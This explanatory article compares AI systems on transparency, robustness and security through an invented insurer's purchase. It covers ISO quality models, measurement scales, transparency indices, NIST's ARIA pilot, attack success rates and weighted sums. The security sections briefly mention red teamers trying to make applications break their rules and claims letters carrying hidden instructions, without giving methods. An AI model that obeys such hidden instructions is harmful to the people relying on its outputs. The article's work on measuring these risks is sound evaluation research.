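# Scoring AI systems on transparency, robustness and security: weights, costs and the limits of measurement

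## What it means to score the qualities of an AI system

A quality, or quality attribute, is a property on which people compare AI systems. A system can do well on one quality and badly on another. For example, it may answer correctly but fail against a simple attack, or it may resist attacks while nobody outside the company that made it knows what data went into it. A metric is a procedure that assigns a system a number for one quality, and a composite score combines a system's results on several qualities into one number. People who buy AI systems, regulate them or publish comparisons of them often want a composite score because it lets them rank systems at a glance.

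Take an invented case. An insurer wants an AI system to read and sort claims letters. Three suppliers have made offers, and the board has asked its analysts for one figure per system. The analysts have four numbers for each:

| System | Transparency | Robustness | Security | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 70 | 60 | $200,000 |
| B | 50 | 85 | 80 | $300,000 |
| C | 30 | 75 | 95 | $400,000 |

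Transparency is the percentage of items on a disclosure checklist that the supplier meets. Robustness is the percentage of tasks the system still does correctly after testers alter its inputs, and security is the percentage of attack attempts it resists. A is the most transparent and the cheapest, B the most robust, and C the most secure. Whether the numbers in a row of this table can sensibly be combined into one depends on what they measure and what kind of scale they use.

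### Where the idea of a quality comes from

Software engineers separate what a program does from how well it does it. Properties of the second kind are called quality attributes, non-functional requirements or "ilities", after words like reliability and maintainability. In *System Qualities (SQs) Ontology, Tradespace and Affordability (SQOTA), Phase 6*, a report to the US Department of Defense, Boehm (2018) described them as weakly and inconsistently defined, and often the main source of overruns in the department's purchases. Standards bodies try to make the definitions consistent with a quality model, an agreed list of qualities and their definitions, so that buyers and suppliers use the terms in the same way.

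The general quality model for software is ISO/IEC 25010, from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. Its current edition, ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2023), came out in November 2023, and the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Systems and Software Engineering* (2024) reprints the text unchanged. The model has nine headings, each covering narrower qualities: functional suitability (whether the functions meet users' needs), performance efficiency, compatibility, interaction capability, reliability, security, maintainability, flexibility and safety. Security covers six qualities, including confidentiality, accountability (the ability to trace an action to whoever took it) and resistance (the ability to keep operating under attack). The insurer's security figure bears most directly on resistance and has little to do with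 accountability.

The standard also explains why cost differs from the other columns. A program's price, like its owner or its warranty, is an assigned property, which a supplier can change without changing the software, so it is not a quality. If C's supplier halved the price, C would resist as many attacks as before, but a score that blends cost with the qualities could rise, and a reader who saw only the score might think the product had improved.

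The standard does not rank the nine headings either. Their priority depends on who uses the system, for what purpose and in what setting, so an insurer and a games studio can rank them differently.

ISO/IEC 25059 (*Software engineering*, 2023) extends the list to AI systems because they can replace human decisions, work from noisy or incomplete data, give probabilistic results and adapt while in use. Two of the insurer's columns come from this extension. Transparency is the degree to which appropriate information about the system reaches its stakeholders. Robustness is the degree to which the system can keep its level of correctness "under any circumstances". Every robustness figure is based on only a sample of those circumstances, since no finite test can cover them all.

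In this scheme, security is its own heading, while robustness is one item under reliability and transparency is one item under usability. The insurer's columns therefore come from two levels of the hierarchy, and the analysts had already made a judgement by choosing them. Maintainability and safety have no column, so no composite built on this table can reflect them.

A higher score is not always better, either. ISO/IEC single out functional adaptability, a system's ability to learn from new data or from its own past actions. This learning generally improves results, but it can also reinforce earlier mistakes. Higher scores seem more reliably better for transparency, robustness and security, though ISO/IEC note that making a system more robust can reduce its correctness or efficiency.

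### The model and the system around it

A supplier can offer a score for its model or for its system. The model is trained on data to take an input, here a letter, and return an output, here a category. The system is what the insurer's staff would use, and it includes the model, the software that feeds it, any filters on its inputs and outputs, the interface and the monitoring.

*Towards Guidelines for Assessing Qualities of Machine Learning Systems* (Siebert, Joeckel and colleagues, 2020) describes a case close to the insurer's. Fujitsu's accounting centre used a model to sort purchase order requests, which clerks had done before. The causes of the model's errors were hard to find, so the company added a monitor and a correction engine that applied experts' rules, and it retrained the model when too many failures turned up. The model and the whole system have different error rates, and the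 accounts depend on the system's. Siebert and colleagues distinguish five views of such a product (model, data, system, infrastructure and environment), each with its own qualities.

The setting in which a model is used can also expose a weakness that a test of the model would miss. The textbook chapter *Quality Attributes of ML Components* gives the example of a credit card fraud detection service for banks. Fraudsters keep changing their methods, so a model that takes weeks to retrain serves the banks badly, however accurate it was when tested.

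*Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* (Lewis, Ozkaya and colleagues, 2026) criticises ISO/IEC 25059 for mixing qualities of a machine-learning component with qualities of the whole system. The researchers collected 163 qualities from three standards and two earlier studies and merged the duplicates into 80 groups. They judged that 44 groups could be tested on the component alone and that 10 could be tested only on the whole system. These counts are uncertain, because the researchers agreed only moderately when they first sorted the groups separately (a Fleiss kappa of 0.54, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement) and settled their disagreements by discussion.

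They removed trustworthiness from the list because it is a composite of other qualities. A scorecard with a "trustworthiness" column beside security and robustness would probably count both of those twice.

*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) cites a count by Rismani and colleagues (2025) in which 57.3% of measures for responsible AI assess the model and only 3% assess the full system. A buyer who receives an unexplained score should therefore assume that it describes the model until the supplier shows otherwise. Two rival products can contain the same model, and a model-only score cannot distinguish between them.

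The European Union's AI Act also makes this distinction, defining a general-purpose AI model separately from the general-purpose AI system that results when a company builds the model into a product. Davis and colleagues point out that the company may have to answer for the system's failures although it has little control over the model inside.

### What kind of number a score is

In the 1940s the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens sorted scales of measurement by what people can conclude from their numbers. His simplest type, the nominal scale, uses numbers only as labels, like those on players' shirts. The other three types matter for scoring.

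House numbers on a street are an ordinal scale, because they show the order of the houses but not the distances between them. Numbers 10 and 20 may be separated by a single garden, and numbers 20 and 30 by a whole park.

Temperature in degrees Celsius is an interval scale. The step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30, so differences are meaningful, but ratios are not, because the zero is a convention. In Celsius, 20 degrees is twice 10 degrees, but the same two temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50.

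Length is measured on a ratio scale, which has a true zero. A four-metre plank is twice as long as a two-metre plank, whether the lengths are given in metres or inches.

*Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) sets out the single rule behind all of this. Stevens argued that when two ways of recording the same measurement are equally legitimate, people should rely only on statistics that come out the same in both.

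The rule matters for the insurer's table. C resists 95 attack attempts in 100 and B resists 80, which makes C about 1.2 times as good. The analysts could just as legitimately have recorded successful attacks, 5 for C and 20 for B, which would make C four times as good. The ratio therefore depends on which outcome the analysts count, but the gap is 15 attempts in 100 either way.

The transparency scores are weaker still as measurements. A's 80% against C's 30% is a valid ratio of checklist items met, but as a measure of transparency it may be only ordinal, because the items differ in importance. If C discloses its training data and known failures while A meets many minor items, even the order is open to doubt. *S. S. Stevens Revisited* similarly classifies raw scores as ordinal, alongside street numbers, and lists standard scores as interval with a question mark.

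Some statisticians reject Stevens's scale types. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object to statistical software that uses the types as a guide, and argue that this ignores both the original criticisms and decades of later work in data analysis. The insurer's figures give the objection some support, because the security column behaves as a ratio scale for one question and as an interval scale for another, so no single label fits it for every question. It is still useful to rewrite the numbers in another legitimate form and check whether the conclusion holds.

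### When order is enough

Some choices require only a ranking of the systems on each quality. A system is dominated when another is at least as good on every quality and better on at least one. Suppose C resisted only 80 attacks in 100. B would then match it on security, beat it on transparency and robustness, and cost $100,000 a year less. The insurer could drop C without deciding how much any quality matters, even if every column were ordinal.

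With its actual score of 95, C is not dominated. Neither are A and B, because each of the three systems has the outright highest score on one quality, and no system with such a lead can be dominated. Economists call options that are not dominated Pareto-optimal. Adding the cost column does not change this, because each system keeps its lead.

By moving from A to B, the insurer would gain 15 points of robustness and 20 of security, but lose 30 points of transparency and pay $100,000 more a year. Moving from B to C would add 15 points of security, but the insurer would lose 20 points of transparency and 10 of robustness and pay another $100,000 a year. Whether either step is worthwhile depends on how much a misread letter or a successful attack would harm this particular insurer, and on how far it must be able to explain its decisions to customers. Somebody has to make that judgement, because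 the table can't settle it.

### Three kinds of comparability

Any such judgement assumes that the numbers are comparable. Numbers can be comparable in three senses, and those in a table may be comparable in one sense but not another.

Two systems' scores for a single quality are comparable if the same procedure produced both and the testers applied it to the same sort of object. Suppose system A scores 70 for robustness and system B scores 85. If A's supplier tested a bare model and B's tested the finished product with its input checks switched on, the 15-point gap reflects differences between the tests as well as between the systems. The definition of robustness can also vary. *Quality Attributes of ML Components* defines a model as robust to the degree that its predictions stay stable when the input changes in minor ways. Lewis and colleagues call a component robust if it preserves its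 correctness under specified faults or conditions. A model that gives the same wrong answer before and after a minor change gets credit for stability under the first definition but none for correctness under the second.

Better testing does not make scores for different qualities comparable. All three of the insurer's quality columns run from 0 to 100, but a point is one disclosure item in a hundred for transparency, one task in a hundred for robustness and one attack in a hundred for security. The usual composite is a weighted sum, which multiplies each quality's value by a weight and adds up the results, so someone must first decide how many points of one quality are equivalent to a point of another.

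Scores can also be hard to compare over time. Suppose the insurer buys C, tests it again after a year and finds that its security score has dropped from 95 to 90. C may have become less secure, or the testers may have learned better attacks. The system itself can also change. ISO/IEC point out that continuous learning can lead an AI system to produce different results from the same inputs, which usually doesn't happen with conventional algorithms.

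The list of qualities to score also changes. The AI standard of June 2023 is based on the 2011 edition of ISO/IEC 25010. Five months later, a new edition of ISO/IEC 25010 renamed usability as interaction capability and added safety as a ninth heading. A draft second edition of the AI standard, which the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) lists as *Software engineering*, adopts those changes and adds environmental sustainability under performance efficiency. Voting on the draft closed in March 2026, and CEN gives July 2027 as the publication date. Composite scores based on the new list will not be comparable with those based on the old one unless someone scores the earlier systems on the missing qualities.

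## How transparency, robustness and security are turned into numbers

The insurer's table gives system A a transparency score of 80. Somebody produced that figure by deciding what transparency would mean for this purchase, writing a checklist for it and ticking off the items that A's supplier met. Construct validity is the degree to which a metric captures the quality it is named after. A thermometer maker can check the instrument against the freezing point of water, but transparency, robustness and security have no such reference point, so people have to judge the validity of these metrics by argument and indirect evidence.

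### From a contested idea to a measurement

Social scientists have measured abstract and disputed concepts, such as ideology and democracy, for more than fifty years. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that people who evaluate generative AI face the same problem and should borrow the same methods. They adapt a framework with four levels, the top one being the background concept, or everything people have in mind when they use a word. Below it come an explicit definition, then the instruments that put the definition into practice, and finally the measurements. Evaluators move between the levels in four steps.

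The insurer's departments may read its robustness column differently. Claims staff may think a robust system copes with bad handwriting, the IT department may think it survives a change of scanner, and the lawyers may want it to treat a letter in poor English like any other. In the first step, systematisation, the insurer narrows these meanings to one definition that it can check by observation, for example that a robust system still files a letter under the right category after the text picks up spelling mistakes and scanning errors. The insurer must also decide how to combine the observations, because a letter filed correctly after one error and wrongly after another could count as half a success or as a failure.

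Operationalisation means building the test. Testers write software that inserts the errors, and they draft guidelines for the people who decide which category is right. To apply the test to A, B and C, they then choose a population of letters and a way of sampling from it. A sample made up mostly of storm damage claims could produce different figures from one made up mostly of bicycle theft claims.

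In the last step, interrogation, the insurer asks whether the test and its results are valid, and often revises the definition. Wallach and colleagues describe seven kinds of evidence for this step. The checks in the right-hand column apply them to the insurer's robustness figures.

| Kind of validity | What it concerns | A check the insurer could make |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Whether the definition and the test look reasonable | Ask a claims handler to read the altered letters |
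| Content | Whether they cover the important parts of the concept and nothing else | Look for missing kinds of damage, such as handwriting |
| Convergent | Whether results agree with a trusted measure of the same or a similar concept | Compare the scores with those from another well-tested robustness test |
| Discriminant | Whether results differ from measures of different concepts | Check that the scores do not merely repeat accuracy on clean letters |
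| Predictive | Whether results predict related events outside the test | See whether low scorers misfile more letters when a scanner fails |
| Hypothesis | Whether results confirm what people already know about the concept | Check that heavier damage lowers the scores |
| Consequential | What happens because people measure in this way | See whether suppliers neglect problems that the test leaves out |

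Separating the steps mainly helps people tell which kind of disagreement they are having. A claims handler who knows nothing about the scoring software can still object that the definition ignores handwritten letters, and a programmer can find a bug in the software without having a view on what robustness means. Wallach and colleagues think that machine-learning researchers often jump straight from the broad idea to the test. Their example is StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks (standard tests) for stereotyping by language models. Both define a stereotype only in general terms, so the crowdworkers had to rely on their own understanding and could disagree on whether a true generalisation about a social group is a stereotype.

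Under the framework, the insurer still has to choose a definition and decide how much evidence is enough. Wallach and colleagues admit that the evidence question has no definitive answer, although they want a higher standard where the stakes are high. They also stress that a test that is valid in one setting may not be valid in another. If a supplier validated its robustness test on typed emails, the insurer would have to check it again for scanned letters. This is a lot of work for a buyer comparing three offers, but most of the benefit probably comes from the easiest part, which is writing the definition down and showing it to the people who will use the system.

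### Transparency: counting disclosures or scoring decisions

The insurer's transparency column resembles the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies that develop foundation models (large general-purpose models on which people build other products). *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition, released in December 2025, which scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Each indicator has a definition, notes on what would satisfy it and an example of a good disclosure. Of the 100 indicators, 34 cover the resources that go into a model, such as data, labour and computing power; 30 cover the model and its release; and 36 cover what happens when people use it.

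The companies averaged 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest score in the history of the index, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their training compute, and how people use their models and the effects of that use. The researchers changed the procedure with each new edition, so the rise and then fall in the average across the three editions may not reflect changes in transparency.

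| Edition | Companies | Indicators | Source of the information | Average | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | Original 100 | Researchers searched public sources | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | Same 100 | Companies submitted reports | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | New 100 | Reports from 7 companies, researchers' own search for 6 | 40.69 | 95 |

*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* kept the original indicators but changed how it collected information, so the rise in the average score from 37 to 58 is not a clean comparison. In 2024, companies filled in reports for the researchers, and each published previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators. Transparency did improve, but largely because the researchers asked for the information, and the 2023 scores might have been higher if they had asked then.

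The 2025 scores are even harder to compare with the earlier ones. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Stanford CRFM, 2025) added indicators and made several others stricter so that disclosures would give useful information. A company that published the same documents in both years could therefore have lost points. When Stanford University (2025) reported that the average had fallen, it noted that the criteria had changed. The index also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI for the first time, and two of them got the lowest scores.

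Part of the fall is nevertheless real. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, although the new list still has indicators for all three. Companies' losses also ranged from 2 points for Amazon to 29 for Meta and 37 for Mistral, so the new criteria cannot be the whole explanation. Mistral's case is unclear because it submitted a report in 2024, but in 2025 the researchers had to collect the information themselves. As Wan and colleagues acknowledge, companies that prepare their own reports score considerably higher, so the index partly measures how much effort a company puts into the exercise.

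A more basic problem is that a disclosure count can rise while the people who use a system understand it no better. Suppose C's supplier, with a score of 30, publishes twenty more items from a checklist like this one, including its energy and water use, its hardware and its organisation chart. C now scores 50, level with B, but a customer whose letter C has filed under suspected fraud still has no idea why. These indicators can be useful, since energy use may matter a great deal to a regulator. But ISO/IEC define transparency in terms of appropriate information reaching stakeholders, and what is appropriate for a regulator may be useless to a customer. The index covers what companies disclose, and none of its 100 indicators measures whether readers understand the information.

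The count can also hide the quality of a disclosure. Wan and colleagues found that companies usually published evaluations of their models' capabilities and risks, but often said little about their methods or left out details outsiders would need to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions. A model may score well because its training data included the answers, and a buyer who sees only the total cannot tell that this information is missing.

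Instead of counting documents, evaluators can look at a system's individual decisions. Waters, Mapp and Honenberger (2024), in *Decisional value scores*, propose to check each decision against a standard and report the result for one decision, the total, the share of decisions that meet the standard, or an average if decisions can meet it to a degree. The share is

score = (a₁ + a₂ + … + a_N) / N

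where N is the number of decisions, and each a is 1 if that decision meets the standard and 0 if it does not. If A's 80 were a score of this kind, it would mean that 80 letters in every 100 came with an adequate explanation. As a checklist score, the same 80 says nothing about any particular letter. The claimant would care more about the first figure, and an auditor who wanted to know where the training data came from would care more about the second.

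To calculate the share, evaluators must first define what counts as a decision. When A files a letter, they can count one decision or each of the many calculations inside the model. Waters and colleagues accept that different purposes call for different counts, but warn that comparisons between systems are unlikely to mean much unless evaluators count the same way for each.

They must also decide what counts as transparent. The simplest standard counts a decision as transparent if an explanation is available from a tool such as LIME or SHAP, which estimates which parts of an input most influenced an output. Waters and colleagues concede that LIME's explanations can be plausible but misleading about what happens inside the model. So a supplier could score 100% by attaching an explanation to every letter, and the clerks might become more confident without being better informed. A stricter standard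 also covers internal decisions, and could give a large neural network a far lower score.

Their trial on three language models of the time also relied heavily on judgement. They rated how accessible each model's data, internals and training procedure were, from 0 to 1, and multiplied the three ratings. Meta's Llama 2 received 0.75, 0.9 and 0.75, for a score of about 0.51, and Anthropic's Claude 3 received 0.1 for each, for a score of 0.001. Raising just one of Claude 3's ratings to 0.2 would have doubled its score. The order of the two models is fairly reliable, but a claim that Llama 2 is 500 times as accessible as Claude 3 would not be.

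A test of understanding would have to involve people. The insurer could give clerks the supplier's documents and explanations, then ask them to predict how the system would file new letters or to spot letters it had filed wrongly. If clerks did no better with the information than without it, the disclosures would not have helped them, even if the system had scored well on the checklist. Such a test costs more than filling in a checklist, and the result would apply only to those clerks and that task.

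### Robustness: performance on altered inputs

The insurer's robustness figure depends on which alterations the testers choose. A system can cope with spelling mistakes but fail on a missing page or a letter in a regional dialect. B's 85 is an average over the mixture the testers used, so it may be a poor guide if they altered mostly spelling and the insurer receives mostly scanned letters.

The figure also combines a system's usual accuracy with how much accuracy it loses when letters are altered. Suppose A files 72 in 100 clean letters correctly and B files 99. After the alterations, A falls 2 points to 70 and B falls 14 to 85. B still files more of the altered letters correctly, which probably matters more to the insurer. But if robustness means maintaining usual accuracy, A is more robust. The ranking therefore depends on the definition the insurer chose in the first step.

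The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried a broader approach, the Contextual Robustness Index (CoRIx), in its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme. NIST (2025) defines contextual robustness as a system's ability to maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances, including real-world contexts and users' expectations. According to Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, five organisations submitted seven applications to the ARIA pilot, which had three scenarios: planning a meal, planning a trip, and answering questions about a television series without giving away the plot.

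NIST tested the applications in three ways. In model testing, a tester sent prepared prompts. For the meal planner, these began with a request for July 4th hamburgers and hot dogs, then asked for the same meal for a vegetarian, for eight people, for someone with a nut allergy and for someone with coeliac disease. These changes resemble the insurer's altered letters, except that they change the right answer. In red teaming, people deliberately tried to make the application break its rules. In field testing, people used it for their own everyday purposes.

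Human annotators then judged the conversations, and the red teamers and field testers also answered questionnaires. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) explains how a "measurement tree" turns these answers into a score. The answers are at the bottom, and at each higher level a rule, such as an average, combines several numbers into one. Readers can follow the branches down from the top figure to see where it came from.

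NIST's introductory material for participants gives a small worked example in which three users answer two questions on a scale that goes up to 4. They answer 2, 4 and 3 to one question and 0, 0 and 1 to the other. Dividing the medians, 3 and 0, by 4 gives 0.75 and 0, which average 0.375. The annotators' branch scores 0.533, so field testing scores 0.454, the average of the two branches. Red teaming scores 0.838, calculated the same way. The next level up takes the maximum, so the result is 0.838.

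The pilot used a scale from 0 to 10, with higher numbers meaning more risk, unlike in the insurer's table. Each overall score was again the highest of the scores for the three ways of testing.

| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

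The overall score is the maximum of the branch scores, so one bad branch decides it. The meal planner's 6.30 comes entirely from model testing, where the samples were small, while people who used it in the field test were fairly content. An average would have given 4.16. Taking the maximum makes sense for someone who worries about the worst case, but it also gives the most influence to whichever branch has the largest error. Greenberg and colleagues offer several explanations for the gap between model testing and the field test. Users may have missed faults that the annotators spotted, the model may do badly on single automated prompts, or the prompts may not resemble what people really ask when they plan a meal. The gap is visible in the branch scores, but the overall score doesn't show which explanation is right.

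NIST warns against using the table to rank the applications, because each one did a different task. Greenberg and colleagues add that the method does not yet account for measurement uncertainty, and that the choice of tree can change the outcome. They list formal validation of CoRIx as future work. The red-teaming score for superfluous information was 4.69 for all three applications, and the field-testing score was 7.41 or 7.42. Two people made all 65 annotations in that category, so these scores may reflect how the annotators used the scale more than how the applications behaved.

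The early plan for CoRIx covered seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, but the pilot scored only risks to validity and reliability, which concern whether the applications did what their users needed. That is close to robustness, but it is not the same as the insurer's "still correct after alteration", and the word "robustness" in the name could easily lead someone to assume that it is. In September 2026 NIST published a planning manual for other organisations that want to run evaluations of this type.

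### Security: the share of attacks resisted

To use the security scores of 95 for C and 80 for B, the insurer needs to know who made the attacks. An amateur copying tricks from a web forum and a paid specialist with a month to study the system would get different results from the same product. If amateurs tested C and specialists tested B, B might well be the safer choice. The attacker's budget also matters, because paying for computing time makes it possible to generate and try thousands of variations automatically.

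When a system resists a share r of attempts, the insurer can calculate the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds as 1 − rⁿ. This assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that attempts don't influence each other.

| System | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 99% | almost 100% |
| B | 20% | 89% | almost 100% |
| C | 5% | 40% | 92% |

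C looks excellent against someone who tries once, but all three systems will very probably fail against someone who can send fifty letters, with little difference between them. If one success is enough to cause serious damage, the insurer should care more about the right-hand column than about the figure of 95 it received.

Assuming that attempts are independent simplifies the calculation but is probably wrong. Perhaps five of the hundred attacks always work on C and the other 95 never do. Then repeating a failed attack gains nothing, while an attacker who knows one of the five gets through on the first try. C scores 95 under either assumption. Attackers also adapt to what they observe, so they may do better than either calculation suggests.

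Testers could easily report most of the missing information. NIST's questionnaire asked red teamers how many attacks they had tried, how many had succeeded, and how much effort the attacks took on a scale from 1 to 5. The pilot's CoRIx scores used the number of successes, but the tree had no separate entry for effort, so two applications with the same number of successful attacks could get similar scores even if one was much harder to break.

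Somebody must also decide what counts as a successful attack. In the pilot, annotators gave 741 direct answers on whether an application had broken one of its rules, and in 111 of them they said they could not tell. A tester who treats such cases as failed attacks will report a higher security score than one who counts them as successes. The insurer can ask each supplier how it handled unclear cases. This matters most for C, because reclassifying a few attempts would greatly change its count of 5 failures.

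A percentage of successful attacks also counts every success equally. The 40 successful attacks on A might each put a letter in the wrong queue, while one of the 5 on C might expose the medical records of every claimant. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 166 relied entirely or mainly on pass-or-fail counting. Only 36 distinguished between levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled justification for the levels.

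Security specialists have long rated severity on its own. In the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams maintains, an analyst scores a single flaw in a product from 0 to 10. The analyst rates how an attacker could reach the flaw, how complex the attack is, what access rights it requires, whether a user has to do something first, and the possible damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. Published rules turn these ratings into the score, and 9 or more counts as critical.

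CVSS therefore includes some of the conditions that a bare success rate leaves out. But each score describes a single flaw, and the insurer can't add the scores up to rate a product, because two flaws scored 5 aren't necessarily as bad as one scored 10. The scores also don't measure how often attackers succeed.

CVSS is also awkward to apply to trained models. An analyst can usually establish whether a conventional program has a particular flaw, and a patch can remove it. With a model, the same attack may succeed in 5 attempts out of 100, and further training may lower that rate without bringing it to zero. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit organisation, is developing an AI Vulnerability Scoring System that starts from a CVSS score and adjusts it for features of AI agents, such as their autonomy and the tools they can use. These adjustments may capture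 how far the damage could spread, but they still rest on an analyst's assessment, so the insurer would need attack tests as well.

An attack's success rate and severity are much more useful when combined. Yu and colleagues illustrate this with an older model, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which failed in 0.6% of a benchmark's copyright attacks. They multiply that rate by the share of queries meant to trick the model into breaking its rules (about 1%), the chance that an infringement leads to legal action (about 0.2%), 3.6 million queries a year, and an average loss of $31,591. The result is roughly $10,000 a year. Several inputs are rough guesses, and Yu and colleagues present the result only as an order-of-magnitude illustration. Still, the method requires evaluators to state how often attacks happen and what they cost, and an insurer could replace each input with its own estimate.

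### Proxies of proxies

The insurer wants a secure system to stop attackers from stealing money or data. Testers replace this goal with a set of attack letters, then replace the system's handling of those letters with a percentage. Yu and colleagues call this a "proxy-of-a-proxy" structure. Both steps can introduce errors, because the letters may not resemble real attacks and the grading may not reflect the harm a response would do.

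Their review suggests that the first problem is widespread. Of the 210 benchmarks, 170 tested only for risks their designers already knew about, using predetermined triggers. In 143, the test was a single exchange with the model, although people often use these systems in long conversations and inside larger processes. Only five examined well-documented problems from other parts of machine learning, such as distribution shift, which happens when the data a model meets in use differ from the data it learned from, as they would if the insurer changed its scanner. The researchers classified the benchmarks by hand and regard the exact counts as indicative, but the imbalance is so large that some errors would not remove it.

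At the grading stage, the relation between score and harm is usually unknown. If a model's toxicity score falls from 0.48 to 0.23, users do not necessarily see half as much harmful text, because the score may only rank models by toxicity. The 5 successful attacks on system C would cause a quarter of the harm of the 20 on system B only if successful attacks are equally harmful for both systems and resemble those that real attackers would use.

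Yu and colleagues suggest estimating real-world exposure by multiplying a model's failure rate on a benchmark by how common the relevant requests are in real use. In their example, Claude 3 Haiku, a model from 2024, refused 97.8% of harmful requests about self-harm and 95.1% of requests for hateful or toxic text, so it failed about twice as often on the latter. Requests for hateful text were also nearly three times as common in a collection of real conversations. Although the refusal rates were similar, the estimated exposure was about 1 query in 100,000 for self-harm and 7 in 100,000 for hateful text.

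This kind of correction can also change what the number measures. In a trial benchmark, Yu and colleagues examined how recent models respond to teenagers in mental-health scenarios. In the scenarios about suicide attempts that had caused injury, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol and Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5 each fell below the standard for a good response in 12.5% of cases. The estimated total burden of potential harm was about 14 times higher for gpt-5.6-sol, mainly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. Dividing each burden by the estimated number of interactions reverses the order, giving about 0.34 per interaction for gpt-5.6-sol and 0.52 for claude-sonnet-5.

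A public health authority deciding where to act first would want the total, while a school choosing one model for its pupils would want the figure per interaction. Neither figure is wrong, but a table that called both of them "safety" would mislead one of these readers. The estimates also introduce new proxies, including guesses about how many teenagers use each product and how often. Another language model graded the responses and agreed exactly with an expert on 77% of a sample of 30 items. The correction therefore gets closer to the question that people care about, but it requires more assumptions. That seems worthwhile when the evaluator publishes the assumptions, as Yu and colleagues do, because others can then replace them.

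### Whether the metrics measure different things

The insurer's table has three quality columns, and the board will probably assume that each measures something different. Whether they do is a question of discriminant validity. If two metrics rise and fall together across many systems, they may be measuring the same thing, and adding their scores would count it twice.

One way to check is to calculate a correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise together in a straight line, −1 when one falls in a straight line as the other rises, and about 0 when there is no straight-line pattern. In the insurer's table, the correlation is 0.40 between robustness and security. It is almost exactly −1 between transparency and security, since A is the most transparent and the least secure, C is the reverse, and B is in between. Three systems are far too few to support a theory about this, such as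 that published details help attackers, and the pattern could easily disappear with a fourth offer.

The definitions are more informative here than the correlations. A letter with a hidden instruction is both an altered input and an attack. If the robustness and security testers both included such letters, the two columns overlap because of how the tests were designed. The insurer can check by asking for examples from each test, and can then assign the shared cases to one column.

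Overlap with general capability is harder to see, because scoring tables often have no column for capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) measured this overlap for language models. It condensed many models' results on ordinary capability benchmarks into one general capability score per model, then calculated how strongly each safety benchmark correlated with that score. Many of the correlations were high, and many safety benchmarks also correlated with the amount of computing power used in training. A developer could therefore build a larger model, do no particular work on safety, and report the higher score as progress in safety, which the paper calls safetywashing. The models in that study are now old, and the correlations may differ for current ones.

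A safety benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with general ability. A more capable model may understand a claims letter better, and so both file it correctly and notice that someone has tampered with it. An insurer that only wants fewer successful attacks has no reason to mind that the improvement came from general ability. The correlation matters when the score is supposed to show something else, such as how much care a supplier has taken or whether the system will remain safe as it becomes more capable. It also matters if the insurer's table already has a column for accuracy, because the insurer would then reward the same ability twice.

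Later work gives reasons to expect the relation to vary from one metric to another. Yu and colleagues point out that capability can make a model more dangerous. GPT-5 is more coherent and knows more than GPT-2, so it could produce harmful material, such as a weapon design, that GPT-2 could not. On a benchmark for that kind of harm, a weaker model would score better because it is weaker. Metrics can also reflect things they were not meant to measure. Wallach and colleagues cite evidence that some results on mathematical reasoning correlate with how often particular numbers occur in a model's training data, which should have nothing to do with reasoning.

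The insurer can test for the most likely overlap without statistics by asking each supplier what share of clean letters its system files correctly and comparing that with the robustness score. If both measures rank the three systems in the same order with similar gaps, the robustness column adds little. If the clean-letter figures are 72 for A and 99 for B, as supposed above, the board can see that B leads on damaged letters because it reads letters better in general, and that B loses more of its accuracy than A does when the letters get worse.

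## The weighted sum and the conditions under which it is valid

The insurer's board still wants one figure per system, and the quickest way to get one is to average the three quality columns. The averages are 71.7 for B, 70.0 for A and 66.7 for C, so B ranks first by less than two points. An average is a weighted sum in which every quality has the same weight. It reflects the insurer's preferences only if those preferences meet some strict conditions.

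### Building the sum

Decision analysts call the general form the additive model. They choose the qualities, give each one a value function that turns raw scores into a measure of worth, assign each a weight, and add up the results. For a system with raw scores x₁ to xₙ on n qualities, the composite score is

V = w₁v₁(x₁) + w₂v₂(x₂) + … + wₙvₙ(xₙ)

where v₁ is the value function for the first quality, w₁ is its weight, and so on. In the standard version, which Smith and Dyer explain in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions* (2021), each value function gives 0 to the worst level of its quality and 1 to the best. The weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, so V also lies between 0 and 1.

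In the insurer's average, each weight is one third and each value function divides the percentage by 100. B therefore scores (0.50 + 0.85 + 0.80) / 3 = 0.717.

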